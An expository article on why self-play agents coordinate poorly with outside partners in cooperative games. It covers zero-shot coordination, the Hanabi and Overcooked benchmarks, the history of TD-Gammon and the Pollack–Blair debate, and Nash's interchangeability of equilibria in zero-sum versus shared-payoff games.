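# Self-play and conventions that fail with outside partners

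## Self-play, conventions and outside partners

Self-play trains an agent to play a game by having it play against, or alongside, copies of itself. It has produced programs of superhuman strength at Go and poker, and its best-known early success was TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s. In games where the players have to work together, self-play often produces agents that do very well with their own copies and badly with anyone else. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) give a small example in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two robots meet, each can swerve left or right, and they avoid a collision if both pick the same side. Each run of self-play settles on one side at random, so a trained robot never hits its own copy. When robots from different runs are paired, half the time they have learned different sides and crash.

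Both runs worked, and each robot plays perfectly with the only partner it has ever had. Explaining the crash requires some terms from game theory.

### Policies, games and scores

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for everything it may have observed. "Always swerve left" and "toss a coin" are both policies. In self-play, one learning policy, or one team that trains together, plays every role in the game. A training run starts from a seed, a random number that determines the agent's starting weights and the chance events during training. Two seeds therefore give two independent runs of the same method. An outside partner is any person or agent that was not part of the training.

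In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward, as the robots do, since a crash is equally bad for both. A best response is a strategy that scores highest against a given, fixed strategy of the others. Strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the rest, so that no player gains by deviating alone. The robots' game has two obvious equilibria, both left and both right. In a third, less obvious equilibrium, each robot tosses a coin to choose a side. They then pass safely half the time, and neither can do better by changing its strategy while the other keeps tossing.

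Write J(a, b) for the expected score when policy a plays with policy b, and let the robots score 1 for passing and 0 for crashing. Then J(left, left) = J(right, right) = 1, and J(left, right) = 0. Self-play looks for the policy a that maximises

J(a, a).

Where the seats call for different roles, the two halves of a jointly trained team take the place of the two copies. The self-play score is the average an agent reaches this way, with the partner or copy it trained with. For the cross-play score, researchers take policies a₁, …, aₙ from n separate runs and average over all the mixed pairs:

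1/(n(n − 1)) · Σ J(aᵢ, aⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j.

For two runs, *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) averages the two possible seatings in the same way. Swapping the labels "left" and "right" in the robots' game leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged, so the swap is a symmetry of the game. If nothing else biases the learning, half the runs settle on each side, and the expected cross-play score is 0.5, compared with a self-play score of 1.

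The two objectives can also rank policies differently. The robots in the original example have one more option, which is to slow down. Suppose, purely for illustration, that slowing down avoids a crash whatever the other robot does but costs time, so that it scores 0.8. Self-play passes it over, because 0.8 is less than 1. Yet if every run ended with a robot that slows down, the cross-play score would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. (The lever game, a standard test problem, rests on the same trade.)

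### What a converged policy guarantees

A self-play policy has fully converged when no small change to it improves J(a, a), its score with itself. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) describe training with neural networks as a search for such a local maximum.

This buys more than it seems to. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, proved that in a symmetric common-payoff game any local optimum among strategies that all players share is a Nash equilibrium. No player gains by deviating alone, however large the deviation. With two players the reason fits in a few lines. Suppose some policy b did better with a than a does with itself, so that J(b, a) > J(a, a). Let both copies follow b with a small probability ε and a otherwise. Since J(a, b) = J(b, a) in a symmetric game,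 their score is

(1 − ε)² J(a, a) + 2ε(1 − ε) J(b, a) + ε² J(b, b).

For small ε this exceeds J(a, a) by roughly 2ε[J(b, a) − J(a, a)], which is positive. A small change would have helped, so a had not converged after all. (The argument assumes that training can reach every small change of strategy. A network of limited size may not manage that.)

Such an equilibrium need not be the best one. Emmons and colleagues describe two identical taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The taxis score 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. If both must follow the same policy, the best they can do is each toss a coin, for an average of 1.5, and neither can improve on that by changing its policy alone. Two taxis with fixed, different destinations would score 2.

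Once a has converged, no partner can score higher with a than a's own copy does, but convergence doesn't guarantee any minimum score with an outside partner. Every comparison that decides whether a has converged involves a and small variations on a, never the policy from another run. If the score for a crash changes from 0 to −1,000, "always left" and "always right" are both still fully converged and still score 1 in self-play, but their expected cross-play score falls to −499.5. Longer training does not help, because playing with a copy that always swerves left gives a policy no experience of partners that swerve right.

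### Lewis's conventions, and whether a program can have them

The habit that a run settles on is a convention. David Lewis gave the word an exact meaning in philosophy in his book *Convention* (1969), which is the starting point for most later work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007). Lewis begins with coordination problems, in which people gain by fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. When a group meets such a problem repeatedly, a regularity in its behaviour is a convention if everyone conforms, everyone expects the others to conform, and everyone prefers full conformity once all but one person conform. People must also have roughly the same preferences over the possible outcomes, and there must be another regularity that would have worked if people had followed it instead. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning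 that everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Driving on the right is the usual example.

A trained policy has no obvious counterpart to common knowledge, so machine-learning researchers define conventions without it. For them, a convention is a regularity that solves a coordination problem and works because others follow it, where another regularity would have done as well or nearly as well. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, apply the term more broadly, to any joint policy of a team, and use "equilibrium convention" for those that are Nash equilibria. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, caution that describing a learned policy in terms of conventions is a convenient abstraction, because their agents learn a policy without explicitly encoding any conventions.

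Whether individuals can have conventions with themselves is disputed, but the answer matters little for self-play. Two copies of a policy share their weights, but in a game each acts without seeing the other's simultaneous choice, or holds information that the other lacks. This meets the condition Andrei Marmor set in 1996, when he argued that a coordination problem depends on not knowing what the other party does. He concluded that individuals have no conventions with themselves, because they are not ignorant of their own past behaviour in that way. *Convention for One* (2026) disputes this with everyday cases, such as a woman who wakes in the night, takes her pill and tips the medicine bottle over so that she will know in the morning. An upright bottle could have carried the same meaning.

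Tyler Burge's criticism of Lewis, which the encyclopedia also reports, fits trained agents rather well. Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their speech is still conventional, because with similar effort they could have learned a different language that served them equally well. A self-play agent is in much the same position, since it has encountered only one way of playing and nothing in its training indicates that there are others.

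### Hanabi and Overcooked

*Convention for One* describes three kinds of coordination problem. In matching games, the players must do the same thing. In the second kind, they must do different things, as when two people divide a job. In signalling games, one player sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and another has to act on it. The robots' game is a matching game. Researchers have done most of their testing on two richer games.

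Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, each of whom can see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every card of that kind in one partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and the team regains a token by discarding a card or completing a stack. If a player plays a card that does not fit on a stack, the team loses one of its three lives, and a team that loses all three scores 0. Otherwise, the game ends when all the stacks are complete or one round after the last card is drawn, and the team scores one point for each card on the stacks, for a maximum of 25.

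Bard and colleagues count at most 29 hints that a team can give in a game, too few to tell the players the colour and rank of every card they need. Good teams therefore use hints to convey more than their literal content. Some of the extra meaning is easy to guess, since even beginners assume that a partner who singles out one of their cards probably wants them to play it. Other codes are pure convention. Muglich and colleagues give the example of one team that uses blue to signal "play" and another that uses red. Both codes work equally well within a team, but a player from one team will misread a player from the other.

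Overcooked is a video game about running a kitchen. Researchers use a simplified version that Carroll, Shah and colleagues built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks move around a small grid, which both can see in full. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area, which earns both of them 20 points. At each step, a cook moves in one of four directions, waits, or interacts with whatever it is facing. If both try to move into the same square, neither moves (*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, 2024).

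The five original Overcooked kitchens pose different coordination problems. In Cramped Room the cooks easily get in each other's way, in Forced Coordination neither can serve a soup without the other, and in Counter Circuit the cooks do better passing onions across the counter than carrying them round. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) still tests on all five. Conventions in Overcooked concern routes and the division of labour more than the meaning of signals, and some differences in convention are harmless. Sarkar and colleagues show two teams that split the work identically but walk different paths, and swapping a cook between them does not lower the score.

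### Losing, miscoordinating and failing to adapt

Self-play agents can fail with unfamiliar partners in at least three different ways, which call for different remedies, though people sometimes describe them all as one weakness.

An agent can lose to an unfamiliar opponent in a competitive game, but surprise is less dangerous there than in a cooperative one. Carroll and colleagues show this with two small decision trees. In the zero-sum tree, the agent plans for the worst and takes the branch that guarantees it at least 3 points, then gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the common-payoff tree, the agent takes the branch that yields 8 if the human plays the matching move, but the human does not, and both get 1, the worst result available. Bard and colleagues note that an equilibrium policy for a two-player zero-sum game guarantees a minimum expected payoff against any opponent. If an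 agent keeps doing worse than that against unfamiliar opponents, its training stopped short of an equilibrium, and the remedy is to improve its play of the game.

Two players who want the same outcome can still miscoordinate, even if each plays flawlessly with its own copies. In the 8-or-1 example the human made a mistake, but when a left-swerving robot meets a right-swerving one, neither has made one. Neither policy has a flaw on its own that more practice could remove. Researchers call the ability to avoid this failure zero-shot coordination, which means scoring well with an outside partner from the first game, with no practice together.

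A low cross-play score can also have causes other than clashing conventions. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, point out that some training runs simply produce poor policies, and that a good policy can still fail in situations it never met in training. In an example from Sarkar and colleagues, a cook who has only ever received onions from the right may freeze when a partner brings them from the left. Gessler and colleagues isolate this second cause in the Button Game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons. One of 2N numbered bulbs lights up, and whether its number is odd or even always reveals the animal, whichever button she pressed. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. Alice and Bob don't need to agree on anything, but the ten pairs that the researchers trained by self-play failed with each other's partners, because each Bob knew only the bulbs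 that his own Alice tended to light. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all ten Alices.

That suggests we can tell the two apart by asking whether wider experience alone would be enough. It was enough for Bob, but a robot that has met a thousand left-swervers and a thousand right-swervers still has to choose a side before it sees what the next one does, so it still crashes half the time.

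Agents can also fail to adapt over repeated games. If the left-swerving robot meets the same right-swerving robot ten times and neither remembers earlier meetings, they crash ten times. Memory alone doesn't fix this, because two robots that both switch sides after every crash will keep crashing. Treutlein and colleagues mention Craig Boutilier's 1999 algorithm, in which agents randomise among the equally good actions until they happen to match. Two robots that tossed coins and then kept to whatever worked would need two meetings on average to get their first safe pass.

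Researchers partly separate this ability from zero-shot coordination. Hu and colleagues define the zero-shot problem so that agents have no time to update their trained policies, whereas in work on "ad hoc teamwork" an agent usually has to learn about its teammates as they play. In the ad hoc test that Bard and colleagues propose for Hanabi, an agent watches ten games among its future teammates before joining them for one. The distinction is less clear in long games. Gessler and colleagues built kitchens in which no fixed habit is enough and the cooks have to work out a shared protocol within a single game, so an agent that can't adapt fails even at the first meeting.

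## Backgammon: what learning from one's own games does and does not show

Long before anyone tried self-play agents in Hanabi or Overcooked, researchers worried about programs that only play themselves. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro (1992) described two ways such programs could go wrong, then trained a backgammon network by self-play. It played much better than he had expected, and later versions came close to the best human players.

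### How the network learned

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race 15 checkers each in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker "hits" it and sends it back to the start. Two or more checkers on a point block the other side from landing there. The first player to take every checker off the board wins, and the win counts double, as a "gammon", if the loser has not taken any off. Each turn has 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal moves for each roll, so a program that looks ahead must consider several hundred continuations per turn, as Tesauro (1995) explains in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*. Backgammon programs therefore depend more on judging positions well than on searching deeply.

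In Tesauro's program a neural network does the judging. Its input is a plain description of the board: 198 numbers for the checkers on each point, those off the board or waiting to re-enter, and whose turn it is. In the simplest version the output is one number, P, the estimated probability that White will win. (For the full game Tesauro used four outputs, so that the network could estimate the chances of a gammon as well.)

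The network starts with random weights. At each turn the program lists every legal move for the roll and has the network evaluate the position that each one leads to. It plays the move with the highest P if White is to move and the lowest if Black is, so one network chooses for both sides. After each move it adjusts the weights by a rule called TD(λ), which Richard Sutton proposed in 1988:

Δwₜ = α (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) · Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Pₖ, summed over k = 1, …, t.

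"TD" stands for temporal difference, the change Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ in the estimate from one position to the next. The gradient ∇Pₖ measures how a small increase in each weight would change the estimate for position k. The constant α sets the size of the adjustment, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the adjustment shrinks for earlier positions. When a move changes the network's estimate, the rule shifts the estimates for the preceding positions in the same direction, with the largest shifts for the most recent ones.

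Tesauro used α = 0.1 and λ = 0.7. Suppose a move raises White's estimated chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.60. The rule pushes up the estimate for the position just before the move. It also pushes up the estimates for earlier positions, with 0.7 times the weight for the position one move earlier, 0.49 for two moves earlier, and less than 0.03 for ten moves earlier. At the end of the game, the actual result (1 if White won, 0 if Black won) replaces Pₜ₊₁.

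That result comes from a game in which the network moved for both sides. If its estimates become accurate, they give White's chances when both players play as the network does. White's chances from the same position may be better or worse against an opponent who plays differently.

### Where Tesauro expected trouble

Tesauro thought that a network adapting to its own play might get stuck in "self-consistent but non-optimal strategies". Suppose, for example, that it undervalues a wall of blocking points. Neither side then builds walls, so the network never learns how hard they are to escape, and its estimates remain accurate for the games it plays. Tesauro considered the risk more serious while the two sides can still hit and block each other, because the best move then depends on the opponent's strategy. That strategy matters little once the sides have passed each other and the game is a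 pure race.

He also warned that a network trained on its own play might have to face players with other styles, who would lead it into different positions, much as the other Alices did with Bob in the Button Game.

Something similar may have happened in Tesauro's simplest experiment. He trained networks on the bear-off, the last stage of the game, in which both sides only have to take their checkers off. Each side's checkers can be arranged in only about 54,000 ways at that stage, so a conventional program can tabulate the exact winning chances, and Tesauro could compare his networks with perfect play. Apart from random fluctuations, the networks' estimates of the winning chances kept getting more accurate, but the share of 210 test positions in which a network chose the best move usually peaked after several tens of thousands of games and then declined.

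Tesauro offered two possible causes. One was that the training positions differed from the test positions, which he had taken from games where he played both sides. The other was that TD(λ) reduces the error in the estimates, whereas a player needs to choose good moves. He gave the example of two moves whose true winning chances are 0.846 and 0.840. A network that rates them 0.842 and 0.843 is very accurate but picks the wrong move, while one that rates them 0.719 and 0.621 is far off but picks the right one.

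The decline is weak evidence of a danger peculiar to self-play. The training games started from random arrangements of checkers, so they would have differed from human games no matter who played them. The opponent's style also barely matters in a race. Tesauro saw no clear decline when he trained networks on longer races or on the whole game, where any harm from the network's own style should have been larger.

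### A strong player with an unfamiliar style

Tesauro expected training on whole games to be little more than a baseline for judging more sensible methods. His best network had 40 hidden units (the nodes between input and output) and trained for 200,000 games, which took two weeks on a workstation. It won 66.2% of 10,000 games against Gammontool, a program about as good as the usual commercial ones. He estimated that human beginners would win about 40% of games against Gammontool, decent intermediate players 60% and experts 75%.

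He also trained networks of the same design on more than 15,000 positions for which a human expert had chosen the best move. The best of these won 59.4% of its games against Gammontool and 45% of 10,000 games against the self-taught network. Boyan (1992) soon reproduced the self-play result in a master's thesis.

The Gammontool tests covered only part of the game. Because the expert-trained networks had not learned to race, Tesauro had Gammontool play out the race for both sides. This also helped the self-taught network, which raced rather poorly, though the effect seems to have been small. Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, retested the same network against Pubeval, a stronger program he had trained on expert preferences. The network won 61.1% of games when Pubeval raced for both sides and 60.2% when the network played the whole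 game itself.

On 500 test positions from the contact phase, the self-taught networks matched human experts' choices less often than the expert-trained networks, yet they won more games. Tesauro had already cautioned, when he tested networks on races, that this measure favours expert-trained networks because they can learn an expert's mistaken or arbitrary preferences along with the good ones.

The two kinds of network also had different styles. The self-taught one favoured running and tactical fights. It split its two rearmost checkers straight away, where a more traditional player might bring up checkers to build a block. It handled exchanges of hits and all-out attacks well. The expert-trained networks played a quieter blocking game, which was closer to human expert play but often led to positions with walls on both sides that they couldn't evaluate properly. Tesauro saw a possible advantage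 for self-play in this, since an imitator can follow its teacher into situations it can't handle, while a self-taught player at least learns to handle the situations its own strategy creates.

That advantage has a limit, because the opponent also helps create the situations. Still, the self-taught network beat Gammontool and the expert-trained networks, even though none of them had taken part in its training.

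### Grandmasters and opening moves

Tesauro gave the networks he tested against leading human players hand-made features in addition to the plain board description. These features, such as the strength of a blockade or the probability of being hit, came from Neurogammon, his earlier program, which had won the backgammon championship at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. The self-taught network had only matched Neurogammon when it used the plain description alone. Adding the features produced TD-Gammon, which soon surpassed Neurogammon. Version 2.0 trained for much longer than version 1.0 and also looked a short way ahead before choosing a move.

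| Version | Human opponents | Games | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Top players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

Because of the dice, matches of this length are too short to rank players of similar strength, so the experts' analysis of individual moves matters as much as the scores. Robertie, a former world champion, judged TD-Gammon 2.1 to be within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. The only real weaknesses he found were small endgame errors and decisions about doubling the stakes, for which Tesauro had added a separate formula after training. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top-rated players, studied dozens of its games and thought it evaluated complex positions far better than he did. By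 the time *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* was published in 2002, TD-Gammon with shallow lookahead was stronger than the best human players, and at least two other self-taught programs appeared to be as well.

Experts took over some of its unusual moves. For about 30 years nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting". They moved a single checker from their 6 point to their 5 point, risking a hit for the chance to make a strong point there on the next turn. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured splitting the rearmost checkers. After Robertie published the analysis in 1992, a few top players tried the split and did well in tournaments, and by 1995, according to Tesauro, the slot had almost disappeared. (Later computer analysis put the slot slightly ahead again for a 2-1, but not for the other two rolls.)

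The analysis was a rollout, in which a program plays out each candidate position thousands of times with different dice rolls and compares the average results. A rollout by TD-Gammon is itself a kind of self-play, so if the network had been stuck in a self-consistent but poor strategy, its rollouts could have confirmed its mistakes. Tesauro acknowledged that an imperfect player might in theory produce misleading rollouts, but reported that in practice even programs of intermediate strength produced reliable ones for most positions. The tournament results are more independent evidence for the split, because the opponents were people who had not learned the game from TD-Gammon.

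### What the dice contribute

Tesauro had worried about self-consistent mistakes, but TD-Gammon succeeded, and in 1995 he gave the dice part of the credit. TD-Gammon always plays the move it rates highest. Without dice, a network that did this from a fixed opening position would repeat the same game until its weights changed. The dice force it into positions it would not have chosen, where play may reveal errors in its estimates. Tesauro wrote that in a game without chance, a self-taught program might explore only a narrow set of positions and settle on some "horrible strategy" that gives consistent results only against itself. He noted that researchers had found such failures in checkers and Go.

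Dice also make it very likely that even random play eventually finishes a game. Without chance, two random players might repeat a cycle of moves forever and never reach a result to learn from. Dice also make winning chances change gradually between similar positions, and a network can learn a smooth function more easily than one that jumps between win and loss.

Go has no dice to vary the games, so Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski added randomness themselves in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*. They trained networks by self-play on a small 9×9 board, using a program that chose moves at random, with probabilities that rose exponentially with the network's estimates. The choices were almost fully random at first and gradually shifted towards the moves the network rated highest. The researchers feared that without this randomness the network could get trapped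 in a poor strategy.

They pointed out that, in theory, this should not happen. If the network has an odd habit when playing Black, the same network playing White should learn to predict and exploit it. Black would then start losing, and its estimates would have to change. In practice, they did not trust this correction to work on its own.

Self-play corrects Black's mistake only if White gains from it. When two robots both swerve left to avoid a collision, neither has anything to exploit, and random moves would not show that the habit is bad either.

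Schraudolph and colleagues also found that a network trained against one outside opponent can fit that opponent's play too closely. Against Wally, a weak public-domain program, one of their networks soon learned faster than it did by self-play. After about 2,000 games, however, it began to overfit to Wally and got worse against a stronger commercial program, The Many Faces of Go. They then trained the network against The Many Faces of Go, and after another 1,000 games it could reliably beat that program at a low playing level.

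### Hill-climbing and mediocre stable states

Pollack and Blair argued in *Why Did TD-Gammon Work?* (1996), and at greater length in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998), that Tesauro's success owed more to backgammon and to the structure of self-play than to the learning algorithm. They wrote that programs that learn by playing themselves usually develop "eccentric and brittle" strategies that do badly against expert humans and programs, and they wanted to know why TD-Gammon was an exception.

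Pollack and Blair kept Tesauro's general design, a network with 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, but replaced TD(λ) with hill-climbing, which is about the simplest learning method. They started with a "champion" network whose weights were all zero. In each generation, they added random noise to the champion's weights to make a challenger, and the two networks played a few games. If the challenger won enough of them, its weights replaced the champion's.

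The champions improved quickly at first and then became mediocre. Backgammon involves so much luck that a worse challenger often won, so Pollack and Blair made three changes. The networks played games in pairs, with the same dice and the sides reversed. When a challenger won, the champion's weights moved 5% of the way toward the challenger's instead of being replaced by them. The number of wins a challenger needed also rose during training, from 3 out of 4 to 5 out of 6 and finally 7 out of 8.

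After 100,000 generations, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, though the method never calculated which moves had been good. As training went on, the champion also generally did better against the champions from generations 1,000 and 10,000, so training had not simply cycled through strategies that each beat only the last one, as can happen in rock-paper-scissors.

Pollack and Blair also tried training against a fixed opponent, using each of three saved champions in turn. Learning against the weakest slowed once the network could beat it regularly, and learning against the strongest was very slow to start because the untrained network hardly ever won. A version that used the current champion as the opponent did better than all three. In self-play, the opponent is about as strong as the learner at every stage, so the chance of winning stays near 50% and the result of each game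 is informative.

Nothing guarantees that this opponent will also expose every weakness. Pollack and Blair describe the problem as a second game on top of the first, the "meta-game of learning", in which a teacher sets questions to expose a student's weaknesses and the student tries to avoid correction. In their set-up, the challenger is the teacher, the champion is the student, and the questions are the positions that arise on the board. The meta-game need not be zero-sum, even if the board game is. If the teacher asks only what the student can already answer, both can do well while the student learns nothing.

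Two copies might keep drawing, always play the same kind of game, or take turns losing through bad early moves. Pollack and Blair call such arrangements collusion and treat them as Nash equilibria of the meta-game, or "mediocre stable states". The copies do not have to intend this, because weights that keep the games within a narrow range survive when those games never test them.

In a companion paper, *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, Blair and Pollack imagine dividing a game's positions into two regions, X and Y, which might be two styles of play. A program that often steers into X gets more practice there, and its better results in X then favour moves that lead there, so it practises Y less and less. If only the program controls where the game goes, its opponent also gets better at X, which makes X less rewarding and pushes the program back towards Y. If both players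 influence where the game goes, the opponent's new skill in X makes it steer towards X too, and the two can reinforce each other until neither plays Y at all. Both would then be out of practice against a newcomer who does play Y.

Pollack and Blair thought that backgammon protects learners from this. It has no draws, and the dice make it hard to keep a game within one style. A player who seems to be throwing a game can still win because of the dice, so taking turns at losing does not work reliably. To see how often the likely winner changes, they took positions from games that their final champion played against itself and played each one out with 200 different sequences of dice. While the two sides were still in contact, a player's chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85%, so players nearly always had something to win or lose and could learn from the next move.

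They argued that randomness alone would not be enough. Monopoly also has dice, but an early advantage in buying property tends to grow, and a player who falls behind may stay behind whatever they roll. After an early mistake in buying property, a learner can learn very little from the rest of a long game.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not establish it. Pollack and Blair measured how often fortunes reverse in backgammon, but they did not train a player on a version of the game without reversals, and they presented the link between reversals and learning as a conjecture. They also measured only one player, of moderate strength, and said that stronger players might see fewer reversals.

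### Tesauro's reply

Tesauro's reply disputed Pollack and Blair's claim that their results were substantially similar to his from 1992. They had concluded that TD(λ) gave some advantage but was not essential to his program's success. They had not compared the networks directly, since Tesauro had tested his against Gammontool and they had tested theirs against Pubeval. When Tesauro ran his 1992 networks against Pubeval, the one most like theirs, with 20 hidden units, won nearly 56% of its games. Hill-climbing usually reached about 40%, and once 45%. He estimated the gap at 400 to 550 points on the rating scale used in human tournaments, roughly the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

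Tesauro suspected that hill-climbing had learned only a linear evaluation, which adds up a fixed value for each feature of the board regardless of the rest of the position. Such an evaluation can penalize lone checkers, but it can't make the value of a point depend on where the player's other checkers are. Pubeval consists of two linear evaluations, one for races and one for everything else, so a network that had learned anything beyond a linear evaluation should have been able to beat it. When Tesauro repeated the hill-climbing experiment, his network won at most 41% of its games against Pubeval. Its weights were still so small when progress stopped that it behaved almost linearly.

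The reply makes it hard to argue that the learning algorithm contributed little, but it mostly does not challenge the account of collusion and dice. Tesauro agreed it was surprising that hill-climbing worked at all, and he had argued in 1995 that dice protect a self-taught player from narrow play. The main disagreement was over how much of TD-Gammon's strength came from TD(λ).

### Strange play without miscoordination

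Later authors cite Tesauro for self-play in general. Schraudolph and colleagues took his program as the model of a network that is its own teacher, and Pollack and Blair called it a milestone for learning from a minimal starting point. Neither paper is about cooperation. Tesauro warned that a program might be consistent only with itself, and he showed that self-play can produce a style unlike that of human experts. But his results are weaker evidence about agents that have to work with others, because a backgammon player loses nothing when the opponent fails to understand an unusual opening move. In a cooperative game such as Hanabi, the whole team suffers when a partner misreads a hint.

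In fact, the usual comparison of self-play and cross-play scores could not reveal a problem here. Let W(a, b) be the probability that network a beats network b when they alternate sides. Backgammon has no draws, so

W(a, b) + W(b, a) = 1.

The two players' scores in a game of backgammon add up to 1, so a network scores exactly ½ against its own copy. The average score across pairs of separately trained networks is also ½, whatever they have learned, if both players in each pair are counted. Tesauro's self-taught and expert-trained networks scored 55% and 45% against each other, which shows that the self-taught network was stronger, but their average had to be 50%.

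A self-taught backgammon program can still be weak, or poorly prepared for positions that an unfamiliar opponent brings about. But because backgammon is a two-player zero-sum game, two programs that learned different equilibrium strategies in separate runs can play each other without the difference putting either at a disadvantage.

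## Why independent solutions mix in competitive games but not in cooperative ones

In backgammon, if the players take their strategies from different equilibria, the combination is still an equilibrium. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, called this property interchangeability. Every two-player zero-sum game has it, but games with shared payoffs, such as the robots' game, often don't.

### The proof for zero-sum games

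Let u(x, y) be the first player's expected payoff when the first player uses strategy x and the second uses y. The second player gets −u(x, y). Suppose that one training run ends at the equilibrium (x, y) and another at (x′, y′). Then

u(x, y) ≤ u(x, y′) ≤ u(x′, y′) ≤ u(x′, y) ≤ u(x, y).

If the players start at (x, y) and the second player switches to y′, the first player's payoff cannot fall, because y was already a best reply to x. So u(x, y) ≤ u(x, y′). If the first player then switches to x′, which is a best reply to y′, the payoff again cannot fall, so u(x, y′) ≤ u(x′, y′). By the same argument, switching back to y and then to x gives u(x′, y′) ≤ u(x′, y) ≤ u(x, y). The chain starts and ends at u(x, y), so all the payoffs in it equal the value of the game, v.

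The pair (x, y′) is therefore an equilibrium too. The first player gets at least v by playing x, because the second player's best reply, y, gives the first player v. The second player keeps that payoff to at most v by playing y′, because the first player's best reply, x′, earns only v. So the payoff from (x, y′) is exactly v, and neither player can improve on it alone.

Each player can therefore solve its half of the game separately. The lecture notes *Two-person Zero-Sum Games* prove that if such a game has an equilibrium, its equilibria are exactly the pairs of "conservative" strategies, which make a player's own worst outcome as good as possible. The table below takes its first three rows from an example in the notes and adds a fourth, D. The first player picks a row and the second picks a column, then the second pays the first the number shown.

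| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| M | 4 | −3 | 2 |
| B | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The first player always scores at least 0 with T or D, but could score as low as −3 with M and −2 with B. The second player could lose as much as 4 with L and 3 with R, but never more than 0 with C. If one training run teaches the first player T and another teaches it D, either choice scores 0 against C, whichever run trained the opponent. An agent that reaches an exact equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game needs no agreement with its opponent.

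Treutlein and colleagues limit this claim to optimal opponents because equilibrium strategies can differ in how much they gain from an opponent's mistakes. In the table, if the second player mistakenly chooses L, T earns 2 and D earns 1. Against R, T earns 1 and D earns 3. Still, no equilibrium strategy earns less than the value of the game against any opponent.

### Where the proof breaks down

One of Nash's own examples is the robots' problem with a worse crash. Both players receive the number shown.

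| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | −10 |
| b | −10 | 1 |

Both (a, α) and (b, β) are equilibria, but if a player learned the first and their partner learned the second, both get −10. Nash called the game "unsolvable", his term for a game whose equilibria are not interchangeable.

In a cooperative game, the proof fails at its first step. In a zero-sum game, if y is the best reply to x, a second player who switches to y′ cannot lower the first player's payoff. When the players share a payoff, the switch cannot raise it, so the inequality reverses: u(x, y′) ≤ u(x, y). The other equilibrium still gives u(x, y′) ≤ u(x′, y′). The mixed pair therefore never scores more than either original team, but it can score far less.

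Playing safe does not solve the problem. Nash's example has another equilibrium, in which both players toss a coin, and he noted that these strategies have the maximin property. A player who tosses a coin averages −4.5 whatever the partner does, while a player who always chooses a might get −10. In a zero-sum game, a player loses nothing by using a conservative strategy against an optimal opponent. Here, two conservative players average −4.5 each when they could each have had 1.

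### The lever game

Hu and colleagues reduced the problem to a simple game. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they get a reward of 1 for any of the first nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they get nothing.

Suppose a policy pulls lever i with probability pᵢ, and let lever 10 be the odd one. Its score with its own copy is

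J(p, p) = p₁² + … + p₉² + 0.9 p₁₀².

A policy gets the maximum self-play score of 1 by always pulling the same one of the nine full-scoring levers. The nine are interchangeable, so each independent run is equally likely to settle on any of them. Two runs therefore match with probability 1/9, which makes the expected cross-play score about 0.11. If every run chose the odd lever instead, both scores would be 0.9, a tenth lower in self-play but about eight times higher in cross-play.

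Hu and colleagues point out that a method that maximises the team's score through self-play would never choose the odd lever. Choosing it is still a local maximum, because a player whose partner always pulls it can only lose by pulling another. A learner that started with a strong enough bias towards the odd lever could therefore end there. When Hu and colleagues trained agents on the game, self-play agents scored 1.0 in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

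The odd lever's advantage comes from being the only one of its kind. If all players follow the rule "choose at random among the k levers that pay r", their expected score is r/k. Choosing among the nine levers that pay 1 therefore scores 1/9, while choosing the odd lever scores 0.9. With ten identical levers, the best expected score from such a rule is 1/10, so lowering the pay of one lever raises the score that independent players can reach from 0.1 to 0.9. The odd lever would still be the better choice if it paid only 0.12. If two levers paid 0.9, choosing between them at random would score only 0.45.

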